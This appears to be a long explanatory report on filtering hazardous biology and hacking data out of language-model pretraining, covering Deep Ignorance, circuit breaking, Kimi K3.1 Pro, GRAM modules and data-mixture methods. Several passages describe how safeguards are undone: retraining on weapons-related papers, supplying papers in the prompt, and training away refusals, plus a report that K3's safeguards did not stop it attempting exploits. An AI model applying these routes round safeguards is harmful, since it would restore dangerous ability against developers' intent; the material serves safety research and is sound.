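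The effect of scale does not transfer to quality filtering, so a hazard filter's scaling curve is of very little use for predicting a quality filter's. Hazard filtering became more effective as models grew, whereas Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of quality filtering disappears with enough compute. These results are consistent because a large model can learn to ignore bad text, but it can't easily work out medicine from pages that don't contain any.

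In the same study, testing the hazard filter depended on first filtering for quality. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb, which left too little medical ability for the hazard filter to remove. They also suspected that educational text had improved the representations under their probe. Because every medical token they deleted came from a page that a quality filter had kept, these experiments don't show how token filtering would perform on the raw web.

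Medicine may also be easier to filter than the hazards it stands in for. It is a broad field with its own vocabulary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders use the same words. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this problem as unresolved, along with whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

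## What is removed, what replaces it, and what the model loses

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the earlier *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed weapons-relevant biology from the training text of models nearly four times as large, then tried to put the missing knowledge back. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The developer of such a model can't monitor its users or recall it. Users can train away its refusals, but knowledge it never had is harder for them to bring out.

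### A word list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of the hazard from WMDP. Besides its questions, WMDP has a collection of 24,453 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, which researchers can apply to download. The team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract key terms from these papers, producing a list of about 6,000. Checking for these terms is a plain text search, so it could cover more than 400 million documents with very little computation.

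Documents with two or more terms could then go to the classifier, which the team built on ModernBERT-Large. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The influenza lecture from the first section would almost certainly contain two of the terms, and the classifier would probably reject it, since WMDP has questions on the same subject.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Of these, 500 billion came from DCLM and the last 50 billion from the more specialised final mix. The team compared an unfiltered model with two kinds of filtered model:

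| | Main stage, 500 billion tokens | Final stage, 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Word list alone, removing 8.42% of documents | Word list alone, removing 9.36% |
| Weak filter | The same | Word list and classifier, removing 4.96% and replacing them |

The word list alone decided what to delete, except in the final stage of training under the weak filter, which covered about an eleventh of the training text. In that stage, the classifier checked the documents the list had flagged and kept nearly half of them.

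### What the filtered models could still answer

O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Any good model of its size would outperform it, but it still scored 25 points above guessing. That left the filters much more to remove than in the Anthropic experiment, where the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing.

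Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, almost as much as the model, so the team kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. They also built a second test from 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

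The weak filter brought WMDP scores close to chance without notably lowering scores on general tests, which covered everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and the MMLU subjects outside biology. The strong filter brought WMDP scores slightly lower but also caused a small drop on MMLU. On the test without visible options, filtered models scored at chance. The team was surprised that deleting nearly a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

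That lesson may not hold for a stronger model. MMLU's biology questions are at school and college level, and a model that gets half of the WMDP questions right has little advanced biology to lose. A working virologist might notice gaps that none of these tests cover. The team also warns that the deletions could affect behaviour beyond standard benchmarks.

For comparison, the team tried circuit breaking, a method applied to a finished model. It trains the model further so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activations while harmless text leaves them unchanged. On tests without tampering, this worked about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on questions without visible options. The two methods' results diverged when the team tampered with the models.

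### Putting the knowledge back

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model further on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was 0.06% as much text as in the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. The circuit-broken model regained the unfiltered model's score after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

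A circuit-broken model still contains the knowledge, so almost any further training can bring it back. An attacker who wants that knowledge from a filtered model has to supply the text that teaches it. The team regards getting this text as the real obstacle, because someone able to run a hundred training steps can easily run ten thousand. WMDP cost $200,000 to make, and from that the team estimates that a good training set on the subject could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But a hazard filter also collects such text, since everything it removes is on or near the subject. The team did not publish the documents it removed.

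How long a filtered model seems to stay ignorant depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered models needed no more than 230,000 tokens to return to a normal loss on medical text. A model can lower its loss quickly by learning a field's vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer exam questions. This may be why the biology models stayed ignorant so much longer. Neither measure shows how soon an attacker would have a useful assistant.

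The result also seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that deleting harmful pages made a model comply with more harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of those models and found that filtering had not made them consistently harder to tamper with. They hypothesize that toxicity and willingness to help with crime are propensities, which a model can show without precise knowledge. The steps of a laboratory procedure, however, are facts found in a small share of documents, and a model that has read none of those documents can't easily make the steps up. This hypothesis leaves open what happens with a model good enough to work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has read.

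### Filling the gap

If a filter removes a twelfth of the corpus, other text must replace it for the filtered model to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. In the main stage, O'Brien and colleagues made slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents. In the final stage with the weak filter, they replaced the deleted text with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science text about the same.

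Suppose biology makes up a share $b$ of the documents, and the filter removes a share $r$ of all documents, every one of them biology. If a random selection of the remaining text fills the gap, the new share of biology is

$$b'=\frac{b-r}{1-r}$$

If biology makes up 12% of the training data and a filter removes 5% of the data, all of it biology, then biology's share of what remains falls to 7.4%. A cruder filter that removes 9.4% lowers the share to 2.9%. If harmless biology replaces the text removed by the 5% filter, the share stays at 12%. But the remaining biology made up only 7% of the original data, so each harmless document has to appear 1.7 times on average.

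O'Brien later called the choice of replacement text a subtle but important setting, and said that extra general biology had made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Without it, the biology score may fall partly because the model was trained on too little biology of any kind, and a developer might mistake the whole drop for an unavoidable result of making the model safer.

It also complicates the comparison of results. The weak filter both removes documents from the unfiltered baseline and adds others. The strong filter removes more in the final stage than the weak filter does, and replaces it differently. Either the removal or the replacement could have caused the small MMLU loss under the strong filter. Separating these effects would require another model, trained with the weak filter's deletions and a random refill.

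A team that replaces filtered text is setting a data mixture. It decides how much biology, chemistry and ordinary web text the model trains on, and how often pages are repeated. Developers already have methods for optimising these proportions with small training runs, and a hazard team could use them unchanged. The team's findings could also help other developers. If doubling the harmless biology text restores four points on a biology exam, for example, that measurement would be useful to somebody building a model for biologists. The choice of replacement text is probably the part of *Deep Ignorance* most useful to a developer who cares only about capability.

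The team also tried false biology as replacement text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the WMDP papers in two versions, one with errors a layperson would not notice and one with drastic changes and constant references to school-level cell biology. Mixing these into the final stage of training gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training filtered models on them often raised their WMDP scores. Because false text can't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that training on anything that sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Harmless replacement text might also raise a WMDP score slightly without teaching anything dangerous.

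### Information in the prompt

A filtered model lacks the facts, but it can still use them when somebody supplies them. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers. The filtered model scored near chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking blocked this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one of them. Every defence failed when the team retrained the models on the papers and also supplied the abstracts.

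In 2025 the researchers did not find this very alarming, noting that someone with a search tool could read the dangerous page without a model's help. They also saw a use for it in closed models, which people can reach only through the developer's service. The developer could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and give vetted biologists access to it, while everyone else would use the filtered model without the database.

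### Why Anthropic decided against it

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has explained publicly why the company did not adopt filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei wrote that filtering's main attraction is that if a model doesn't know the subject, people can't get the knowledge out of it with a clever prompt or by stealing the weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the models' abilities in this area fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei wrote that more research might have improved them, but that this would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

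Wei also expected the problem to grow as models do their own research with tools and rely less on what they have memorised. Anthropic tried filtering text of that kind too, and did not find the result reassuring enough. It prefers to monitor deployed models with its constitutional classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way past them. Wei did not rule out filtering text that poses other dangers and has few other uses, such as research papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

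O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted the evidence behind it. He asked how much ordinary biology the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had filtered with only a word list or in several stages. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from nearby fields, or trained the models on safe text afterwards to repair the damage. Finally, he asked whether the tests resembled textbook exams or had models carry out expert-designed tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's short explanation does not settle any of these questions.

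He also proposed a way to avoid the loss to science. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered text, offer it to nearly everyone, and give registered biologists a copy trained further on the removed text.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. *Deep Ignorance* deleted one document in twelve and tested whether a small model could recall facts. Wei was writing about whether a very capable model could help somebody produce a weapon, which depends on reasoning and research as well as recall. The test with the abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* also supports Wei's point about tools. Anthropic's account gives no figures for how the loss of useful biology grows as the filter widens. O'Brien's group had hoped to study how the effects of filtering vary with model size but lacked the computing power, although a single model like theirs costs only about $20,000 to train.

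Some people argue that filtering adds nothing if a model can search online. To stop the model from using dangerous information it finds there, the developer already needs a model that refuses to use it or a monitor that intervenes, and either would also stop the model from using what it remembers. This is a fair point about closed models as long as those defences work, though a filter would still limit the damage if they failed. The argument is weak for open-weight models, because users can switch off the monitor and retrain the model.

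In autumn 2026 O'Brien moved some way towards the sceptics. He worried that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic, and thought he should have emphasised how filtering falls short for open models. He also thought the remark about search tools was outdated. It assumed that a model adds little once a person has the information, but he knows how to program and still gets an enormous amount of help from agents that run his experiments around the clock. A capable agent with the right papers in its prompt could help a would-be attacker in the same way. He still thinks developers should filter, but fears they will treat it as a solution and neglect the harder research on models that resist both retraining and the use of supplied information.

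### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A release by the Chinese company Moonshot prompted these second thoughts. In October 2026, it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed security-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model improves by trial and reward. It kept the general programming tasks.

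Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the in-house test behind the claim. The model gets the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the compiled program with its usual protections switched on. It succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds two scores for comparison:

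| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Further training raised the score by 57.2 points when Moonshot left the security data in, and by 47.7 points when it took the data out. So five sixths of the gain came from text and tasks that the company considered harmless. The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up for much of that by trying again. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, these scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of 54% without the filter and 43% with it. The filtered model would then reach 89% with a fourth attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so retrying would help less than that, but it takes an attacker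 very little effort.

The timing of the cuts may explain part of the weak result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of additional training, and Maier reports that the company removed data from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning. The model presumably kept what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien's models, by contrast, were never trained on the deleted documents, and Rathi and Radford found masking much less effective when it began partway through training.

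The subject matter is probably the larger difficulty. A model that is very good at reading code, finding faults and writing programs that trigger them has most of what it needs to write an exploit. Moonshot could not remove those skills from a model it sells for programming.

Moonshot judges the result relative to other models. It says it doesn't want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what the best existing models can do, and Maier reports that the company places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. But this standard allows more dangerous releases each time another developer's model improves. The strongest closed models also come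 with monitoring that a downloaded copy of an open model lacks. British and American government institutes tested the earlier K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. The model's safeguards did not keep it from attempting exploits. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

### What other developers disclose

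Moonshot's comparison is limited, but it gives outsiders more information than most developers do. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had published by August 2025 and found that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mentioned filtering harmful text. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they checked the effect. One of the review's examples is OpenAI's document on its open-weight gpt-oss models. The Anthropic experiment, published the same month, provided some of these details, but for small research models rather than Claude.

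Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection, relies on safety training to address harms that its pretraining filters do not cover. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones after this training. Users who download the model can remove these refusals with further training.

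Comparing a model with and without filtering is expensive because the developer has to train it twice, at least from the point where the data differ. Moonshot could do this for less than most developers because it made its cuts late in training. The other missing facts would take almost no effort to publish. A developer knows what share of documents its filter removed, and publishing that figure would help outsiders judge the filter without helping an attacker much. Competitors would also learn little from it, unless the developer also described what replaced the removed documents.

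### Knowledge in a removable module

O'Brien's idea of a general model and a specialist model requires extra training for the specialist. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes how the removable modules mentioned earlier provide both from one training run. Researchers at AE Studio developed the method with Anthropic and called it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

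This method adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into groups, one for each sensitive field. On general text, the model learns in the usual way. On a page about virology, the general part of the model still helps predict the next token, but training freezes that part and adjusts only the virology group, so what the model learns from the page is stored there. The developer can keep or delete each group, so one training run with four groups yields $2^4=16$ versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

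The team first tested the method on children's stories sorted by topic, then on a mix of web text, code and scientific papers. The second test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a group did not hurt general performance. Retraining the model on a small amount of relevant text restored the deleted knowledge about as slowly as it did after filtering. A method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model was easy to reverse, as O'Brien's team had found with circuit breaking.

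GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a group switched on and switched off widened as the models grew. However, the team measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure that it will. The company also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them, and Moonshot's results suggest that hacking could be one such ability.

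GRAM still depends on labels, but mistakes in them have different consequences. If a filter deletes a harmless page by mistake, every user loses its benefit, whereas under GRAM the specialist version would still benefit from it. A dangerous page that the classifier misses is a problem under both methods, because training treats it as general text. Developers who adopt GRAM could therefore set a looser threshold and catch more of the hazard, since their scientific customers would lose nothing when harmless pages are flagged by mistake. GRAM does not help with open-weight models in the same way, because a developer would have to delete the groups before publishing, and everybody would then get the same reduced model.

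### The safety that a filter buys

The value of a filter depends mostly on who is trying to get past it. The first four rows of the table below come from tests by O'Brien and colleagues, and the last row comes from Moonshot's tests.

| Attempted misuse | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|
| Asking a downloaded model about weapons-related biology | Large: answers near chance level |
| Retraining it on 305 million tokens of relevant papers | Partial: still below the unfiltered model |
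| Giving it the relevant text to read | Small: nearly as good as the unfiltered model |
| Retraining it and giving it the text | None of the tested defences held |
| Using a downloaded model to exploit software flaws | Small: 81.0% of tasks solved, down from 90.5% |

The first row was the natural one to worry about in 2025, when most people used models by asking them questions. An agent that searches for papers and reads them moves its user to the third row, even if the user has no special skill. The filter then withholds only what the agent can't find, such as practical know-how scattered over many obscure pages, or a fact it wouldn't think to look up. That could still matter in biology, where much depends on such details. Nobody has measured how much it matters, because the public tests cover one fact at a time.

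For a closed model, the filter is a second line of defence in case monitoring fails or someone steals the weights. Wei's account suggests that Anthropic did not think this was worth a large loss of capability in biology and chemistry. For an open-weight model, the filter may be the only defence that still works a day after release, so even a partial obstacle is more valuable.

Spillover doesn't shrink when these benefits do. A team that works out which harmless text best replaces what was removed learns the same thing about data mixtures whether or not its filter stops an attacker. For open-weight biology models, filtering protects well enough, at least against people with few resources, to justify a fair amount of spillover. For hacking, Moonshot's 9.5 points would justify little. The general programming data that taught the model most of its hacking is also the data developers most want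 to improve.

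## Small training runs and mixture experiments

Few developers can afford to train a full-size model twice to test a change to its pretraining data. Teams instead train small models on each version of the data, repeat the runs to average out random variation, and then either assume the result will hold for the large model or estimate whether it will. Teams that filter hazardous text use the same procedure, and most of what a capability team could learn from them comes from it.

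### How often a small run picks the better data

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how well small training runs predict which dataset will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of public corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave small models higher scores on ten multiple-choice tests also did so for the 1-billion-parameter models.

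Training 150-million-parameter models on each dataset identified the better one in about 80% of pairs. The 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices would be wrong. Presumably most of those are between datasets of nearly equal value, where a mistake matters little. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute rises with the square of model size, and a run at 150 million parameters takes about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion.

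Some of the errors come from differences between random seeds. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores on the same data had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one dataset is truly better by 1 point, a single run on each dataset picks the better one 76% of the time. Three runs on each raise that to 89%, and four to 92%. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that search for selection rules, used four seeds for every candidate for this reason.

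More seeds don't help when the ranking itself changes with scale. To allow for that, researchers can train at several sizes and fit a curve to the loss at each level of compute $C$:

$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 for two datasets, with $A=1.0$ and $E=2.0$ for the first, and $A=1.2$ and $E=1.9$ for the second. At one unit of compute, the first dataset gives the lower loss, 3.0 compared with 3.1. The curves cross at about 10 units, and at 100 units the second gives the lower loss, 2.20 compared with 2.25, so someone choosing from a single small run would have picked the wrong dataset.

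Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating the curves, and none led to better decisions than simply ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. They often saw the trends of different datasets cross, but could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

The choice of measure mattered more. A small model scores near chance on a hard test, so its accuracy barely changes with the data. The probability it assigns to the correct answer can rise long before that answer becomes the most likely one. Switching from accuracy to this probability raised the share of correct decisions from little more than half to about 80% on two programming tests, but did not help on two mathematics tests.

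Teams that filter hazardous text have the same difficulty with WMDP, on which small models score close to chance. Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options would give them a usable signal from much smaller runs, but it may measure something different. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, may show that a model has read text from the field. A filter could lower that total by removing the field's vocabulary while leaving some of the dangerous facts in the training data.

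Small runs can also test what a classifier's score measures. Nait Saada and colleagues propose that if one body of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. Small models showed this pattern when the team mixed clean and dirty documents in known proportions. The pattern did not appear when a quality classifier sorted the text, which suggests the classifier had sorted partly by style or subject.

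### DoReMi and RegMix

Comparing whole datasets is manageable when there are only a few, but the proportions in a data mixture can vary continuously, so nobody can try every mixture of 20 sources. Two algorithms, from 2023 and 2024, approach this problem differently.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used two small models. They first trained a reference model on a default mixture. Then they trained a second model of the same size, the proxy, and changed the mixture as it learned. At each step they calculated the excess loss $d_i$ for every source $i$, which is how much worse the proxy predicted that source than the reference model did, counting only tokens on which it did worse. They then updated the source's weight $\alpha_i$:

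$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{d_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{d_j}}$$

If three sources start at a third each and their excess losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the new weights are 44%, 29% and 27%. The proxy then trains with more weight on the first source, and the cycle repeats. The final mixture is the average of the weights over all steps. The excess loss follows Mindermann and colleagues, but is computed for whole sources instead of single examples.

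The team used two 280-million-parameter models to set the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. The large model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average than one trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it matched that baseline's final score after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. The mixture depended on the size of the proxy, however. The 280-million-parameter proxy put most of the weight on general web text, while a 1-billion-parameter proxy favoured pages linked from Reddit.

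Reducing a hazardous subject's share of the mixture is a poor substitute for removing it. The new mixture cut the share of PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, from 10.7% to 0.5%, yet the large model predicted those papers better than with the old mixture. The model still trained on roughly half a billion tokens of them, and the extra web text probably also helped.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, treated the mixture as a prediction problem:

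1. They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources and trained a tiny model on each for 1 billion tokens.
2. They measured a chosen target for every model, in this case its loss on held-out web text.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts the target from the proportions.
4. They used the regression to score a very large number of new mixtures, which takes seconds, and averaged the 100 best.
5. They trained the large model on that average.

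The predictions ranked 64 unseen mixtures almost perfectly for models with 1 billion parameters (a rank correlation of 0.97), and training all 512 tiny models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model of that size. The model trained on RegMix's chosen mixture averaged 47.3% on a set of standard tests. DoReMi's mixture reached 46.8%, but choosing it took about ten times as much compute, and the Pile's default mixture reached 45.1%. Training on web text alone also reached 46.8%, so much of the gain may come from using more web text. RegMix can fail on text that has already been carefully selected. On one such corpus, Meng and colleagues found that its mixture gave a higher loss than random sampling at all five model sizes they tried.

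RegMix is much easier than DoReMi to adapt to hazard work, because a team can use any test in step 2. If the test is a set of weapons questions, the regression estimates which sources raise the model's score, and the team can look for the mixture with the lowest predicted score. DoReMi has no target skill. It is designed to make the model do well on every source, so it could give more weight to a hazardous source that the proxy had not yet learned.

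### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) builds on RegMix and tests its assumptions. It describes the method behind the Olmo 3 mixture and compares the method's settings one at a time. Proxies with 1 million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably (a correlation of 0.73 with models of 1 billion), while proxies with 15 million or more reached about 0.89. RegMix stated that its proxies had 1 million parameters, but its public code builds models closer to 15 million, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two papers. The number of runs needed rises in proportion to the number of sources, $m$. *Olmix* recommends at least $3(m+1)$ runs, so 24 topics need 75.

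They also fit a separate formula for each test $i$:

$$\hat f_i(p)=c_i+e^{a_i\cdot p}$$

Here $p$ is the list of proportions, $\hat f_i(p)$ is the predicted loss on test $i$, and the numbers in $a_i$ estimate how each source affects that loss. Fitting a separate formula for each test gave a better final mixture than fitting one formula to the average across tests. Separate formulas also make it easy to change the goal. *Olmo 3* swapped in sets of tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or programming, and each set led to a mixture that favoured the skill it emphasised. A developer could add a hazard test in the same way, by running it on the saved proxy models and fitting one more formula, without training new ones.

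The optimiser also needs limits. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the best predicted mixture is 40% code, a full-length run would go through the code eight times. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore cap how often a run can repeat any source. They also keep the mixture close to the natural proportions, because the mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best large model. After changing one source, for example by filtering it for hazards, a team can freeze the relative proportions of the others and search again over far fewer proportions. Over five such changes to a corpus, this method kept 95% of the benefit of a full new search with 74% fewer proxy runs.

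A single source can be tested with less compute. *Olmo 3* gave a model, late in its training, 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text. The paper used 80 runs of this general kind to judge 25 mathematics sources, and kept five. A team filtering hazardous text could use the same design to test whether a suspect source teaches the hazard.

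Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model, describes mixture experiments on a larger scale. The company trained several thousand models with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters, meaning those a model uses on any one token. It ranked the mixtures by a weighted sum of losses on private tests:

$$0.5\,\text{code}+0.175\,\text{science}+0.175\,\text{maths}+0.1\,\text{general}+0.05\,\text{multilingual}$$

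The weights are a business decision, and they shaped the result. More than half of the final 30 trillion training tokens were code.

Microsoft also found that the ranking of two mixtures, one heavy in science and one heavy in code, changed with scale. At 5 billion active parameters, the science mixture did better on a held-out science test. At 23 billion, the science mixture led early in training, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through 20 trillion tokens. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with a lot of near-duplicate text, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. Small models could learn from these sources, but large ones ran out of new material. Microsoft then paid more attention to how each mixture's results changed with model size. In a later check at 2.8 times the compute, the best candidate stayed the same.

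A reversal like this is expensive for a capability team, but it would be dangerous for a team filtering hazardous text. The filter that looked best on small models could leave in passages that only a large model can learn from.

### One notation for both goals

Let $p$ be a choice of training data, which could be a mixture, a filter or a filter with its replacement text. Let $R(p)$ be the retained ability of a model trained on it, measured on whatever the developer wants to keep, and $F(p)$ its forbidden ability. Capability work looks for

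$$\max_p R(p)$$

and hazard work for

$$\min_p F(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(p)\ge R_0$$

The floor $R_0$ is usually the unfiltered model's score minus a small tolerance. O'Brien and colleagues described this goal in words, as much less knowledge of the hazard with comparable general knowledge. The floor is needed because a team could otherwise reach the lowest $F$ by training on no data.

Now suppose the team stops treating $R$ as a limit and starts rewarding it:

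$$\max_p\;\lambda R(p)-F(p)$$

The number $\lambda$ is how many points of forbidden ability $F$ the team would accept in exchange for one more point of retained ability $R$. At $\lambda=0$, only $F$ matters. As $\lambda$ grows, $F$ matters less, until the problem becomes the capability team's problem of maximizing $R$. The team can train the same models and run the same tests for any $\lambda$, since only the ranking of the results changes.

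Hazard filtering and data selection for capability already use the same measure of compute under different names. Microsoft AI calculates an efficiency gain, which is the compute a baseline would need to match a new model's loss, divided by the compute the new model used. When a filtered model is compared with an unfiltered baseline on medical text, the efficiency gain is the inverse of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford report, so their slowdown of 7,000 is an efficiency gain of 1/7,000. A capability team wants an efficiency gain above 1, while a hazard team wants it near 0 on the forbidden subject and about 1 or higher on everything else.

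A hazard team only needs to know that $R$ has not fallen far, so it may use a few broad tests, while a capability team wants tests that respond to small improvements. But runs precise enough to rule out a one-point fall are also precise enough to detect a one-point rise.

### Three groups of text

Suppose a word list has flagged three groups of documents because they all mention pathogens. The hazard team trains a model on the whole corpus, and that model scores $R=60$ and $F=45$ (the numbers in this example are invented). The team then trains three more models, each time replacing one group with random text from the rest of the corpus.

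| Group removed | Change in $R$ | Change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Virology methods papers | −0.4 | −9.0 |
| University biology notes | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Adverts for immune supplements | +0.8 | −0.3 |

The team has set its floor at 59, so $R$ may fall by one point. The $F$ column shows that the virology papers account for most of the hazard, and removing them lowers $R$ by only 0.4, so the team deletes them. It keeps the biology notes because removing them would push $R$ below the floor. The adverts hardly affect the hazard, so a safety paper might not discuss them.

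A capability team would use the other column to keep the papers and notes and delete the adverts, which are worse for the model than average text. The hazard team was not looking for this, but it had to measure it to enforce its floor. Hazard filtering contributes to capability work mainly in this way, because a team that wants to show that a deletion does no harm has to measure how much the deleted text helped the model.

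The hazard team also has its own reason to use the $R$ column. If effects are additive and deleting part of a group has a proportional effect, deleting the papers leaves 0.6 points of room above the floor, enough to delete 24% of the biology notes, for a total fall in $F$ of about 10.0. Deleting the adverts as well increases the room to 1.4 points, enough to delete 56% of the notes, for a total fall of about 11.5. Better data selection lets the team filter harder, so a team concerned only with safety may still do some capability work.

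The runs in the table need to be repeated before anyone can trust the results. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the gain of 0.8 from one pair of runs has a standard error of 0.57 and could easily be due to chance. With three runs on each dataset, the standard error falls to 0.33. The hazard team needs about the same precision to be confident that the true fall is no more than 1 when the measured fall is 0.4.

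A real table would be less useful to a capability team than this one. Hazard teams test text near the hazard, so they would have no row for poor code or shopping pages. Published hazard studies mostly compare a few filters with no filter, which gives only a few rows, each mixing good text with bad. The effects in separate rows also may not be additive. In Liu and colleagues' regressions, training on philosophy papers seemed to improve predictions for every other source, which few people would have guessed. Splitting the text a filter deletes into smaller groups would help a safety team find which deletions cause the damage, and each new group would add an entry to the $R$ column.

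### Scoring each document by its influence

Taken to the limit, every document would have its own row. Nobody can train a model without each of a billion documents in turn, so attribution methods estimate what would happen. The best-known are influence functions. For a document $z$ and a set of target questions, the score is

$$s(z)=g_{\text{target}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

Each $g$ is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. Without that correction, the score measures whether training on the document and training on the target would move the parameters in similar directions.

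Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is $(2,-1)$. A document with gradient $(1,0)$ scores $2\times1+(-1)\times0=2$, so training on it should lower the target loss. A document with gradient $(1,3)$ scores $2-3=-1$, so training on it should raise the loss. A team can keep high-scoring documents to teach the skill or delete them to remove it.

Researchers have used such scores for both purposes, though on the smaller datasets used to fine-tune finished models. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) ranks training examples by their influence on a set of unsafe examples, removes the highest-ranked ones and retrains the model. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a concept inside the model instead of on particular answers. Using its rankings to remove data weakened an "evil" trait, and using them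 to favour the same kind of data strengthened it. Both effects were larger than with standard influence functions.

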